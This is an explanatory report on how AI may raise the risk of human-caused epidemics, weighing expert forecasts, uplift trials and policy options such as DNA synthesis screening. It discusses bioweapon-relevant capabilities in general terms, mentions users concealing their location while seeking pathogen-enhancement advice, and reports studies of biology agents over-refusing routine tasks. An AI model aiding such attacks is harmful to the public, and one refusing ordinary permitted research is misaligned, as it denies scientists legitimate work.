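# Policy options for AI-enabled biological risk, and how far safeguards could lower it

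## How AI could affect pandemic risk, and where policy can act

A human-caused epidemic is an outbreak that people start, deliberately or by accident. Deliberate outbreaks are an old concern. The United States and Japan ran biological weapons programmes during the Second World War, and terrorists have since tried to make such weapons. AI could add to this risk because making a dangerous virus takes expertise that few people have, and AI models can now supply some of it. Governments, AI companies and DNA suppliers can respond at several points, from limiting what chatbots will answer to improving how outbreaks are contained. Most of the dispute is over how much AI helps, and how many other obstacles would remain if it did.

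### Why deliberate epidemics have been rare

The American wartime biological weapons programme employed about 4,500 people and had a budget of $60 million, according to *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had fewer than two dozen technical members and a budget in the millions. It completed many of the steps but still failed. In 2017, two Canadian scientists doing medical research rebuilt an extinct animal virus for about $100,000, using DNA ordered from a commercial supplier. CSIS sees a long decline in the barriers to such work, which seems right on cost. The comparison overstates the decline a little, though, because the Canadians were trained scientists doing legitimate work and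 had nothing to hide.

Someone who wants to cause an epidemic needs the intent, the skill, the materials and the ability to carry out a plan without getting caught, all at once. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, turned this into a simple model of attacks by "lone wolves", meaning individuals or groups of up to five. At its core is a product:

yearly chance of an epidemic ≈ number of people with a given training × share able to make a virus × share who would escape detection × share who would try that year × chance that the virus spreads widely

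Righetti does this separately for people with different levels of training and combines the results. He estimates that fewer than one in a million people would try each year, even among those with doctorates in laboratory biology. Because the factors multiply, the yearly chance would be four times as high if AI doubled both the share of people able to make a virus and the share who escape detection. Likewise, a safeguard that halves any one factor halves that chance. Many of the experts Righetti interviewed doubted that any single hard step blocks every attempt. They described a series of imperfect barriers, like slices of Swiss cheese whose holes seldom line up.

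Much of the skill in question is tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people learn by doing, often alongside someone experienced, and that written instructions convey poorly. Work in a wet lab, where people handle physical biological material, depends heavily on it. When an experiment fails, a beginner may be stuck where an experienced virologist with the same instructions has a hunch about the cause.

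### Two kinds of AI

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, general-purpose systems that can explain a technique, plan a project or suggest why an experiment went wrong. Agents are similar systems that carry out multi-step tasks and operate other software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by an international group of experts, found that general-purpose AI lets novices gather relevant information and put it in context faster than they could with internet searches. Such AI can also convey some tacit knowledge, such as by troubleshooting over video.

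Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much better people do a task with AI than with other resources, such as the internet. The comparison matters because much of the relevant information was already online, and an AI model that only repeats it adds little.

Uplift also depends on who uses the AI. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, suggest that people with some university training in biology may gain more than complete novices, because they can ask better questions and judge the answers. Lone actors mostly gain information, and the physical work still limits them. An organised group can pool its members' skills to put the same information to use. State programmes probably gain least in relative terms because they already have experts, though a small improvement in a large programme could still matter.

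The other kind of AI is the biological AI model, which developers train on biological data to predict or design things such as proteins or genomes. The best-known example is AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape from its sequence. Newer models can generate new sequences. In one experiment that Chan and colleagues describe, researchers used the Evo family of models to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the resulting viruses worked in the laboratory. The US National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) found that no tool available as of March 2025 could design a virus from scratch, but that finding is now out of date for viruses that infect bacteria. However, Chan and colleagues knew of no published study in which AI had designed a new human pathogen that then worked in the laboratory, and even the working bacterial viruses were closely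 related to known viruses.

The rising share of AI-generated designs that work when tested may matter as much as the headline experiments. For proteins meant to bind to a chosen target, Kaelber (2026), in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, puts the best success rate at about one in a thousand in 2022 and about one in two in 2025. A small team can now make progress cheaply, whereas at the 2022 rate one person could work for a year and achieve little. Kaelber, a bioengineering researcher, expects the team needed to alter a virus to keep shrinking, but he also holds that AI cannot invent a virus from scratch and that nobody can manufacture one without access to the biology supply chain.

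Biologists describe their work as a cycle of designing, building, testing and learning, and the National Academies found that AI contributes most to the ideas and the design. Someone must still build whatever AI designs and test whether it does what the model predicted. Until then, as the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) points out, a design's value is only theoretical, and so is any danger in it. Automated laboratories, where robots do the bench work, could weaken this barrier. Language models have already directed robots through some routine procedures.

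Roughly, chatbots and agents could let more people do what experts can already do, while biological models could extend what experts can do. This distinction is becoming less clear because agents can now run biological models for users who could not run them alone.

### What is new about the "new risk area"

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, generalists with strong records in forecasting tournaments. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Discussing the survey with Time in July 2025, Josh Rosenberg, chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects and studies expert predictions, said that "it seems like this is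 a new risk area worth paying attention to" and that "there are good policy responses to it".

Bioterrorism and the ability to modify viruses both existed before AI chatbots. Perrigo (2025), in *In the Loop*, the print version of the *Time* story, says the new element is chatbots' ability to give amateurs accurate advice when laboratory work goes wrong. Seth Donoughe, a co-author of the survey and a scientist at the pandemic-prevention nonprofit SecureBio, told the magazine that the necessary expertise "could become accessible to many, many more people".

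Righetti modeled the effect of wider access by supposing that AI gave an extra 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering the ability to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped with planning. He estimates that the number of people who could make a virus and avoid getting caught would rise from about 89,000 to about 980,000, with very wide ranges around both figures. The resulting probabilities stay small despite this elevenfold increase because almost all of these people would never try.

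Rosenberg's remark is milder than the coverage around it. He said the area is worth attention and hedged with "it seems like," which is appropriate for a survey about events so rare that nobody can check the forecasts against a track record.

### Where policy can act

Policy can act on each thing an attacker needs, starting with the AI model, where much depends on how the developer releases it. Users reach a closed model only through the developer's service, so the developer can refuse requests, watch for misuse and shut accounts. An open-weight model's trained parameters, or weights, are public, so anyone can run or alter it. Chan and colleagues regard control over access as the most consequential safeguard for biological models because the developer cannot monitor use or withdraw a model once its weights are public. Policy can also act before a model is trained, by keeping the most hazardous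 biological data out of general circulation.

The next step is the purchase of DNA. Companies make DNA and RNA to order from sequences that customers supply, and biologists use these synthetic nucleic acids every day. Synthesis screening means checking both the order and the customer before filling the order. One check can cover designs from a chatbot, a biological model or a textbook, because any design has to be made into a physical molecule. But screening by suppliers covers only people who buy from them. A benchtop synthesizer makes DNA in the user's own laboratory, where no outside company sees the order unless the machine has built-in screening. In the United States, a White House policy of November 2026 requires recipients of federal life-sciences funding to buy from certified suppliers.

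Governments can also act at the laboratory stage, by overseeing the riskiest research and requiring human approval before automated equipment runs a hazardous experiment. Finally, resilience measures make an outbreak easier to detect, contain and survive, whatever its cause.

| Place to act | Policy option | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| AI model in use | Test for dangerous abilities; block harmful requests; verify users who need fuller access | Depends on the developer keeping control of the model |
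| Training data and weights | Restrict the most hazardous data; hold back the weights of the most dangerous models | Nobody can recall weights once they are public, and restrictions slow honest research |
| Purchase of DNA | Require suppliers to check orders and customers; build checks into benchtop synthesizers | Misses suppliers that do not screen, and may miss unfamiliar designs |
| Laboratory | Oversee high-risk research; require human approval for hazardous automated work | Reaches known laboratories more easily than hidden ones |
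| Readiness for an outbreak | Fund disease surveillance, vaccines, antiviral drugs and cleaner indoor air | Mostly limits harm after a release |

RAND, a California research organisation, drew a similar map in August 2026. Owens (2026) summarises its nine measures in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*. They manage information, disrupt access to materials, detect misuse and deter attackers. RAND's analysts count preparedness as deterrence because, they reason, attackers have less reason to attempt an attack that is likely to fail. The measures in the bottom row of the table could therefore also help deter a release.

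Different attackers call for different policies. According to ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026), the RAND team sorted attackers into six profiles. It concluded that restricting information and materials may stop a person with little training, but that a state programme can mostly get around these limits and has to be deterred. RAND considered only events at least about ten times the scale of COVID-19, a far higher threshold than the 100,000 deaths in Rosenberg's survey, so its priorities may not apply to smaller outbreaks. It also warned that several of the defences would be weaker if the United States acted alone, and that the hardest would take more than four years to build.

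### Where the views part

People who accept all of this still disagree about whether AI helps in practice. Peppin, Reuel, Casper and colleagues argue in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) that settling this requires both a sound account of how AI would raise the risk and a robust way of testing that account. Test results so far are mixed. Novices with AI have done far better on computer-based biology tasks than novices with only the internet, but a randomized trial with 153 novices found no significant gain in completing laboratory work from using mid-2025 models. After seeing the trial's results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the likelihood of a large human-caused outbreak, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Models have improved a great deal since mid-2025, but it is unclear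 how much of that improvement carries over to laboratory work.

Analysts also disagree on which safeguard deserves the most effort. CSIS names two choke points, the AI models and the synthesis of DNA. Kaelber doubts that stronger safeguards on chatbots would do much to prevent biological threats, because the tools that matter most for design are not chatbots. He treats the ability to counter pandemics of already known viruses as the cornerstone of defence. Much of the disagreement depends on which attackers each has in mind. A beginner who relies on a chatbot has to get past its safeguards and then past a DNA supplier, while a skilled team with its own design software may not use a chatbot at all.

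The experts in Rosenberg's survey thought that protections on AI models and mandatory DNA screening would together bring the risk most of the way back to its level without AI. That result depends on whether the same attempts get past both safeguards. If two safeguards each stop 80% of attempts and their failures are unrelated, only 4% of attempts get past both (20% of 20%). But if whatever gets an attacker past one also gets them past the other, the second safeguard adds nothing and 20% of attempts still succeed.

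## The case that AI has opened a new risk area

People who hold this view claim that AI has made an old danger more likely because it can now supply skills whose scarcity used to protect everyone. They do not claim that AI has already caused an epidemic. The best-known numbers supporting their view come from *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). Rosenberg was discussing this survey when he spoke of "a new risk area". Its other authors include Bridget Williams of FRI, Righetti and Donoughe.

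### What the forecasters answered

FRI questioned its 46 experts and 22 superforecasters between December 2024 and February 2025, according to Time. It recruited the experts from faculty at top-ranked molecular biology laboratories, members of the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, researchers at biosecurity think tanks, and people who had attended major workshops on AI and biosecurity. Recruiting workshop attendees may have favoured people already worried about the subject. Still, 27 of the experts (59%) reported expertise in both biosecurity and wet-lab biology, and 78% had a doctorate. FRI invited the superforecasters based on their performance in geopolitical forecasting tournaments.

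Participants all forecast the same event, a human-caused epidemic in 2028 with more than 100,000 deaths. They gave one unconditional probability and others for thirteen scenarios in which AI had reached a stated level of ability in the first quarter of 2026. The gap between the two dates leaves time for an ability to spread and for someone to misuse it. It also leaves time for AI to improve further, so the forecasts may partly reflect abilities beyond those stated in the scenarios.

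The median expert's unconditional forecast of 0.3% is about one chance in 330, and the 1.5% forecast is about one in 67. The higher forecast assumes that AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about why virology experiments go wrong. That scenario has drawn the most attention, but *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports increases of similar size for some of the others. It also reports similar results from the superforecasters, whose agreement adds some support because they have no professional stake in biosecurity.

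The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, slightly below the figure if AI scored well on a test. This is odd, because an amateur who can make a virus is a more direct danger than a model that can answer questions about one. The gap is small, and medians from 46 people are imprecise, but it suggests that respondents may not have weighed each ability separately, and that some took any one of them as a sign that AI had become very good at biology in general.

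Even after a rise from 0.3% to 1.5%, an epidemic in any given year is very unlikely. Over a decade, a constant annual risk of 0.3% gives about a 3% chance of at least one such epidemic, while 1.5% gives about a 14% chance.

Medians also don't show how much people disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) gave 95% intervals around its medians, but these measure how precisely the survey estimated the median, and individual answers can lie much further apart. When FRI later asked 77 people nearly the same question, a quarter answered 0.005% or less and a quarter answered 1% or more, a two-hundredfold gap. Someone who answered 0.005% could accept that AI multiplies the risk by five and still put it at only one chance in 4,000.

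### A condition that came true early

FRI also asked when AI would reach these levels. Most experts expected the abilities to arrive between 2030 and 2040, and most participants thought no model would match the virologists before 2030. Because that condition had raised the forecasts so much, the researchers then measured how human teams did on the test and compared AI models with them. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 model had matched the top team by April 2025, about two months after the survey closed. Models had probably also met a second condition by giving strong answers to long-form questions about creating biological threats.

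The study had force because its conditional forecasts implied what experts should believe once AI passed the test. Suppose an expert judged in January 2025 that the risk in 2028 would be 1.5% if AI passed the test. AI then passed it. Unless the expert has learned something else relevant or changed their mind, they should now put the risk at 1.5%. The standard rule for updating on evidence is that after someone learns that a condition C is true, and nothing else relevant, their new probability of an event E should equal their old conditional probability, P(E | C).

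Elementary probability also helps explain why the baseline was so much lower. A forecast with no condition attached is a weighted average over the futures in which C comes true and those in which it does not:

P(E) = P(E | C) × P(C) + P(E | not C) × P(not C)

Someone who estimates a 0.3% risk overall and a 1.5% risk if C happens can therefore think C has at most a 20% chance (0.3 ÷ 1.5). The two medians may not come from the same person, but they are consistent with a group that thought C unlikely before 2030. So the baseline may have been low partly because the experts expected AI to improve more slowly than it did.

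*Time* drew the conclusion directly. Its July 2025 headline said that today's AI could make pandemics five times more likely, and the story said that AI could now do "the very thing" forecasters had warned about. The story also gave reasons for doubt: forecasting is inexact, very rare events are especially hard to predict, and the participants had misjudged the pace of AI. Perrigo made the same argument in the magazine's newsletter without mentioning those doubts. The study's abstract is more careful. It reports the forecasts and the test result next to each other, without putting the current risk at 1.5%. Rosenberg, who worked on the study, told *Time* only that near-term AI "could meaningfully increase the risk".

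Treating 1.5% as today's risk goes too far, if only because of the dates. The experts were forecasting for 2028, three years after o3 passed the test, and some of them presumably expected AI to keep improving in the meantime. The gap matters less now that 2028 is little more than a year away.

A harder problem is that a test score can change a forecast for two reasons. The skill it measures may itself be dangerous, because a model that troubleshoots experiments could help an attacker. The score may also be a sign of broader progress. A respondent who expected AI to pass in 2032 might have reasoned that a pass in early 2026 would mean AI was advancing much faster, and that by 2028 it would do far more than troubleshoot. If models learned to pass the test without gaining those other abilities, the 1.5% forecast no longer follows. The odd answers about influenza fit this reading, as does the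 trial in which novices gained no significant help from mid-2025 models in the laboratory.

The rule for updating also assumes that nothing else relevant has changed since the survey. But AI companies have since strengthened the safeguards on their models, which lowers the risk, and the models have become much more capable than o3, which raises it. The survey doesn't provide a way to estimate the net effect.

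FRI's later survey comes close to a direct check. Its 77 participants were 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. They answered some months after SecureBio had published o3's result. The event they forecast was slightly broader, since it included outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. If the met condition had raised informed opinion fivefold, one would expect a median near 1.5%. The median was 0.3%, the same as in the first survey. Among those who answered again after learning how the novices had done in the laboratory, it fell to 0.2%. By FRI's count, 26 forecasters lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them, although FRI writes that most lowered them.

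This does not refute the original forecast, because the participants were different and some may not have known about the virology test. Richard Moulange, who works on AI and biosecurity policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2026 that he still meets biosecurity specialists who have never heard of the test. FRI told *Time* that it planned to question the original experts again, which would test the forecast better. Until then, 1.5% is what a group of experts said they would believe under a certain condition, and it should not be quoted as what experts believe now.

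Moulange nearly makes that mistake himself. In the same interview, he put the chance of an AI-enabled viral pandemic in 2026 at 1% to 2% and said FRI's experts had reached a similar number. But FRI's figure was conditional, applied to 2028, and covered every human-caused epidemic, with or without AI.

The two surveys agree much more closely on what would follow if AI gave amateurs real laboratory skill.

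| Assumption | First survey, median expert | Later survey, median forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on the test | 1.5% | – |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% | – |
| A quarter of novices with AI complete core laboratory tasks, against 5% without it | – | 0.7% |
| Half of novices complete core laboratory tasks | – | 1.3% |

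Both groups thought the yearly risk would exceed 1% if half of novices could do the work. The later group did not expect this soon, predicting that only 11% of novices with AI would complete the tasks in a 2030 repeat of the trial. The risk therefore depends largely on whether a model that troubleshoots well in written tests also enables novices to succeed in the lab.

### Skill, motive and the people in between

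The argument that AI should raise the risk starts from the fact that the people able to make a dangerous virus almost never want to. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, published in early 2026, points out that the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine every year, yet biological attacks are extremely rare. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, fears that AI will weaken this separation between ability and intent. In an essay quoted in the article, he writes that "renting a powerful AI gives intelligence to malicious (but otherwise average) people". He thinks there may be many such people, and that if killing millions becomes easy, one of them will eventually do it.

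On this account, the risk rises when more of the few people who would attempt a biological attack have the skill to carry one out, even if nobody's motives change.

The traditional reply is that these people would still lack tacit knowledge. Jasper Götting, a researcher at SecureBio, told Transformer that people may call some knowledge "tacit" only because nobody can hold so many scattered pieces of information in their head without years of experience to connect them. A language model can hold them, which would explain how o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists despite having no laboratory experience. AI can also help beginners, at least on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), people with limited biology training reached or passed expert level on such tasks with AI.

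Moulange concedes that some tacit knowledge is physical, such as how to hold a pipette, and that a written test can hardly measure it. But he thinks the virology result refutes the claim that tacit knowledge would always be a barrier. Some past attackers failed because of mistakes that are now publicly documented, and he thinks today's AI could help people avoid some of them.

Like Chan and colleagues, however, he expects people with some training to gain more than complete beginners. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him on 80,000 Hours, described this as an S-shaped curve of the chance of success against expertise. Beginners are on the flat left end, where they fail even with coaching, and large state programmes are on the flat right end, where they would succeed anyway. Those in between, such as doctoral students and small groups with some training, are on the steep part, where the same amount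 of help raises their chance of success a lot. A harder project shifts the whole curve to the right, so that only a state or a leading laboratory would be close enough to success for AI to make the difference.

This makes the case more plausible but narrower. Far fewer people have doctoral training than have a chatbot, and those with the training could already have misused their skills. Most of the biosecurity experts who spoke to Transformer worried more about sophisticated actors than about novices, and thought a disgruntled virologist with AI was more likely to succeed than an untrained person. If they are right, the added risk comes less from the many people who use chatbots than from a much smaller group who are already nearly able to carry out a biological attack.

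AI agents could enlarge that group. Someone who knows bacteria but wants to work with viruses can already get advice on the unfamiliar part. Moulange expects a larger change once agents can do that part for them, operating the specialised software and perhaps eventually the laboratory equipment. People might then attempt projects they would never have started because so many steps were beyond their skills.

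### Speed and scale

Judgements about AI go out of date quickly. Participants in the first FRI survey expected to wait at least five years for something that took about two months. The companies have revised their assessments quickly too. In December 2025 OpenAI described its GPT-5.2 model as "on the cusp" of helping novices cause severe biological harm. Early in 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 with the stricter protections it reserves for models that might help with biological weapons, citing the model's demonstrated capabilities. But Transformer reports that Anthropic also said it was unsure how far help measured in a test translates to the real world.

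Biological AI models add a different worry, that an attacker might one day make something worse than any natural disease. In a statement on AI and biology hosted by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US nonprofit, the most damaging scenario is a sophisticated attacker using AI tools to design and release such an agent (NTI, 2025). Moulange objects to the saying that nature is the worst bioterrorist, because engineers in other fields routinely improve on nature. He cites AI-designed viruses that infect bacteria, some of which he says worked better than the best natural ones. After the journal *Science* published research of this kind in August 2026, Guerra (2026) argued in *Newly created viruses are a warning* that viral weapons could become much easier to make and more harmful than those of the past.

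Viruses that infect bacteria are still a long way from a human pathogen. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), a column about AI leaders' fear of bioweapons, acknowledges that engineering a truly new pathogen still takes rare expertise. Ashish Jha, who coordinated the Biden administration's response to COVID-19, thinks the gap is smaller, at least for skilled people. In Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* (2026), he described the step from a gene therapy to a much more harmful virus as "a very small tweak". Jha has since founded a company that aims to detect new biological threats. The same article calls the size of the risk "hotly debated".

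There is some evidence that people are trying to use AI to cause biological harm. Kaelber notes that in September 2026 Anthropic reported five cases in which people hid which country they were in while asking Claude how to make a pathogen or toxin more potent. Hiding their location is suspicious, but it does not prove that they meant harm or would have succeeded. As for intent on a larger scale, Moulange told 80,000 Hours that Jeff Alstott, formerly of RAND, had testified to a Senate committee about classified evidence that some actors want to use biological weapons strategically. Outsiders cannot check that evidence, but if it is sound, it would counter the common argument that nobody would release a disease that could spread back to them.

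Proponents of this view also argue that even a low probability matters when the potential harm is this large. In his scenario of wider access to virus-making skills, Righetti estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone wolf would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. He equates this to 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, a loss he values at about $100 billion. The actual number would be zero in most years, but his figures imply about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic (12,000 divided by the increase of 0.85 percentage points).

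Righetti's modelled range is not independent confirmation of the FRI survey, because he is an author of both and, in his own report, he thanks FRI for helping to run a forecasting survey. Six specialists and five superforecasters who reviewed his report gave similar medians, again with great uncertainty.

Moulange argues against waiting for this uncertainty to be resolved, because the most convincing evidence would be the kind of attack everyone wants to avoid. Guerra similarly wants a layered defence in place before AI-enabled weapons become "demonstrably effective". An argument for acting early can justify almost any precaution if the downsides are ignored, so it is strongest for measures that have few downsides or would be useful anyway.

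Many of the proposed measures would also reduce biological risk that doesn't involve AI. The experts in FRI's first survey thought that safeguards on AI models and mandatory DNA screening could bring the risk back down to 0.4%. DNA screening would also stop some attackers who never used AI. David Manheim, who founded the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, told Transformer that the "vast majority" of what should be done to reduce biological risk has nothing to do with AI. If so, people can agree on much of the policy without settling whether the yearly risk is nearer 0.3% or 1.5%.

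## The case that the risk is overstated

Few sceptics dispute that chatbots know a great deal of biology, but they doubt that this makes an epidemic much more likely. Some think the risk is small and likely to stay small for years, while others think it may be real but that nobody has yet measured it properly. The two groups share most of their arguments and differ mainly over what governments should do.

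### Why instructions were never enough

Peppin, Reuel and colleagues reviewed the public evidence and concluded in December 2024 that current AI models posed no immediate risk. They had only four studies of chatbots to draw on. In one, students with no scientific training used chatbots to plan an attack, but there was no comparison group using only the internet. RAND added that comparison by randomly assigning 45 people to teams that had either the internet alone or the internet plus a language model. Plans made with a model did not score significantly higher. OpenAI found no significant gain among 100 participants, and Anthropic reported "minor uplift" without full details. Studies this small could easily miss a modest benefit. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues also argued that information is only an early step, since an attacker would still need specialist training, a well-equipped laboratory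 and materials.

The finding that chatbots add little to the internet is now out of date. Novices with AI have since far outperformed novices with only the internet on computer-based biology tasks. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) judged that Claude Fable 5 could give a malicious actor capabilities they could not find elsewhere. The claim that information alone is not enough has held up better. Mid-2025 models gave novices no significant help in the largest laboratory trial, and the history of weapons programmes also supports this claim.

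Much of that history comes from Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University who interviewed former American and Soviet weapons scientists. In *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, an episode of the podcast Hear This Idea, she said that accomplished virologists recruited by the Soviet institute Vector still needed about five years to learn weapons work, even with teachers from another weapons institute. Former American weapons scientists told her it took them about two decades to feel they knew their agents well enough. George Mason University's summary of the interview (2024) says that AI does not remove this barrier, because new tools require new expertise.

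She makes the same case in a more recent article, *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. Staff at a Soviet plant in Stepnogorsk, Kazakhstan, received samples and extensive written protocols for producing an anthrax weapon, but production still took five years. They could not fill the gaps in their knowledge until scientists from the institute that had designed the weapon came to work beside them, and adapting the process to the new site took three more years. Some of the missing knowledge is held by individuals, who may not realise they have it, and some is held by a whole team and tends to disappear when the team breaks up. Ouagrham-Gormley regards a chatbot's advice as another set of written instructions, which a beginner cannot check and an expert must still test in the laboratory.

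Well-funded terrorist groups have failed to develop usable biological weapons. According to a reconstruction of Aum Shinrikyo's programme cited in *The AI bioweapon risk isn't jailbreaks* (Sørensen, 2026), the group attempted at least six biological attacks between 1990 and 1995, and all of them failed. Islamic State had hundreds of people working on chemical and biological weapons and more than $10 million a year to spend. It carried out dozens of chemical attacks but never had a usable biological weapon.

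People who know the work can also underestimate how hard it is. Ouagrham-Gormley once asked a former Soviet weapons scientist whether terrorists could make an anthrax weapon, and he said it would be easy. She then asked him to go through the process stage by stage. At each stage he thought of something else the terrorists would have to know, and by the end he had changed his mind.

However, much of this history concerns a harder task than starting an epidemic. Anthrax rarely passes from person to person, so a weapon that uses it needs large quantities and a means of spreading them, whereas a contagious virus spreads by itself. A table in Peppin, Reuel and colleagues' paper rates the barrier to remaking a known virus as only "medium", and the barriers for new pathogens and known bacteria as "high". The failures of Aum and Islamic State are also little evidence of what trained virologists could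 do. According to Sørensen, Denmark's national threat assessment of June 2026 found that AI offers limited help to people without a professional background but significant help to competent people.

The barrier may also weaken. Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI interviewed biosecurity professionals with long laboratory experience, and her essay *Tacit Knowledge* compares learning biology to an apprenticeship in plumbing or surgery. But even her most sceptical interviewees expected that general-purpose laboratory robots guided by AI could eventually make laboratory skill much easier to pass on. One reader who had worked with DNA replied that the essay exaggerated how much skill most of the work takes, and that Aum had been too incompetent to generalise from.

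### From a test score to an outbreak

A model can pass a virology test without bringing anyone closer to causing an outbreak. An attacker has to form an intention, choose an idea, obtain the biological data, turn the data into something alive, grow and test it, and release it. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues reviewed the field and knew of no empirical study linking better access to information with success at the later steps. Olvera thinks most tests measure textbook knowledge and few measure whether AI changes what people can do in a laboratory.

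A biological attack also requires a motive. In *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Olvera argues that bioweapons are rare partly because they are bad weapons. Nobody can aim a virus or control when it spreads, and attackers who vaccinated their own side beforehand would reveal the plan. She counts one fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s, the anthrax letters of 2001. AI also makes bombs and cyberattacks easier, so it may not make bioweapons relatively more attractive. This argument is stronger for groups with political aims than for someone who wants mass death for its own sake.

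The Congressional Research Service notes that the users Anthropic reported for hiding their location were "working scientists", and that the company did not claim that they meant harm.

The number of people who could carry out an attack today is uncertain. Two experts gave Olvera rough estimates of how many Americans could misuse a viral genome. Matt Sharkey of RAND estimated 6,000 to 10,000 people in universities, and more if industry is included. Michael Montague, who excluded more people for lacking the expertise, equipment or chance to work unobserved, estimated 40 to 70. They disagreed most about how hard one laboratory step is and whether colleagues would notice someone working at night.

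A low count of capable people supports the sceptics' view of today's risk, but it also means that AI could multiply that risk more easily. An extra 1,000 capable people would increase Sharkey's estimate only slightly but would make Montague's at least 15 times as large.

The usual reply to the argument that an attack requires a chain of steps is that help with one step can be enough. In Righetti's model the factors multiply, so doubling any one of them doubles the yearly chance of an epidemic. Ouagrham-Gormley would answer that the steps are not independent, because each needs different skills and a group must also make them fit together. If she is right, better performance at one step may raise the chance of an epidemic by less than the model predicts.

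Researchers cannot settle whether the risk is overstated by testing every step from AI assistance to a working weapon. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that those who study AI's help with weapons risk breaking national security laws or the treaties against biological and chemical weapons. They therefore test harmless substitutes, such as growing low-risk bacteria, and much of the evidence about states is classified. The October 2025 update to the previous edition, *International AI Safety Report 2025*, called the evidence "limited and contested". The sceptics are right that the case for a serious risk is unproven, but the limits on testing and the secrecy might leave the evidence about as weak even if the danger were real.

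### How much the surveys can support

Forecasts are one substitute for the missing experiments, and critics think people rely on them too heavily. *We don't know how concerned experts are about engineered pandemics*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, examines three surveys. FRI invited about 1,500 experts to take part in its 2025 study, and 46 of them, about 3%, finished it. FRI had told them to expect 5 to 15 hours of work, which may explain why so few took part. The time required also makes it more likely that those who did take part cared unusually strongly about the subject.

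An earlier FRI survey, from 2023, is even less representative. It included 80 experts on threats to human survival, 42% of whom had been to a meetup for effective altruism, a movement in which worry about such threats is common. Only 12 of the 80 had a background in synthetic biology, and all 12 were graduate students.

The critic trusts only the third survey, published in 2026. Of the 25 biosecurity experts invited, 13 took part, fewer than in either of the other surveys. Those 13 expressed significant concern about engineered pathogens, only slightly less than about natural ones, so this survey does not suggest that experts are unworried.

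Selection bias may have raised FRI's estimates, but it probably doesn't fully explain them. FRI did not choose the superforecasters for an interest in biology, yet they gave similar answers, and its later survey had the same median. This agreement makes it less likely that the result came from one unusual sample, but it doesn't show that 0.3% is correct, because different groups can make the same mistake.

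The lack of a track record is a harder objection to answer. Even if the risk were 1.5% a year, a decade without such an epidemic would be by far the most likely outcome, so it would do little to show which forecast was better. Most participants misjudged when AI would match expert virologists, which is a reason to distrust the precision of their forecasts, but they erred by underestimating AI.

Discarding the surveys would not leave policymakers with better numbers. Olvera's interviewees are also a selected group, and two of the experts she consulted differed about a hundredfold on a simpler question. One commenter on the forum post suggested asking virologists specific questions, such as whether a first-timer could perform a key technique, instead of how much they fear a pandemic. Virologists are better placed to answer such questions, and experiments can check at least some of their answers.

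### What restrictions cost

Safeguards can hinder the people most likely to develop vaccines and treatments. Making a live vaccine, for instance, means growing the pathogen it protects against, so a cautious filter may mistake a vaccine developer for an attacker. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, the model's safeguards sent almost all biology questions to a less capable model. An update in August 2026 cut these diversions by about 85%, but the company said Fable 5 still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development.

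Small firms have complained about refusals by AI models. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* quotes Patrick Boyle of the biotechnology company American Wetware, who described his experience of bioengineering with leading AI models in May 2026 as "one of frustration". Researchers at both companies, including Boyle, then gave AI agents 61 routine tasks adapted from published research, including one that resembles work on antivenoms (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026, *BioSecBench-Refusal*). The agents refused between 7% and 74% of the tasks, depending on the model and the software running it. The researchers do not regard every refusal as a mistake, because some of the tasks could have harmful uses.

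*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) found an even wider spread when it put the same 141 protein-design questions to 19 models, whose refusal rates ran from 0.1% to 94.6%. A third of the questions concerned ordinary human proteins, so the strictest model must have refused more than four-fifths of even these. In an automated project with many steps, one refusal can stop all the work. Both teams work for companies that would presumably gain from looser limits, but bias alone would not easily explain these figures. When models differ this much on identical questions, some must be blocking too much or others too little.

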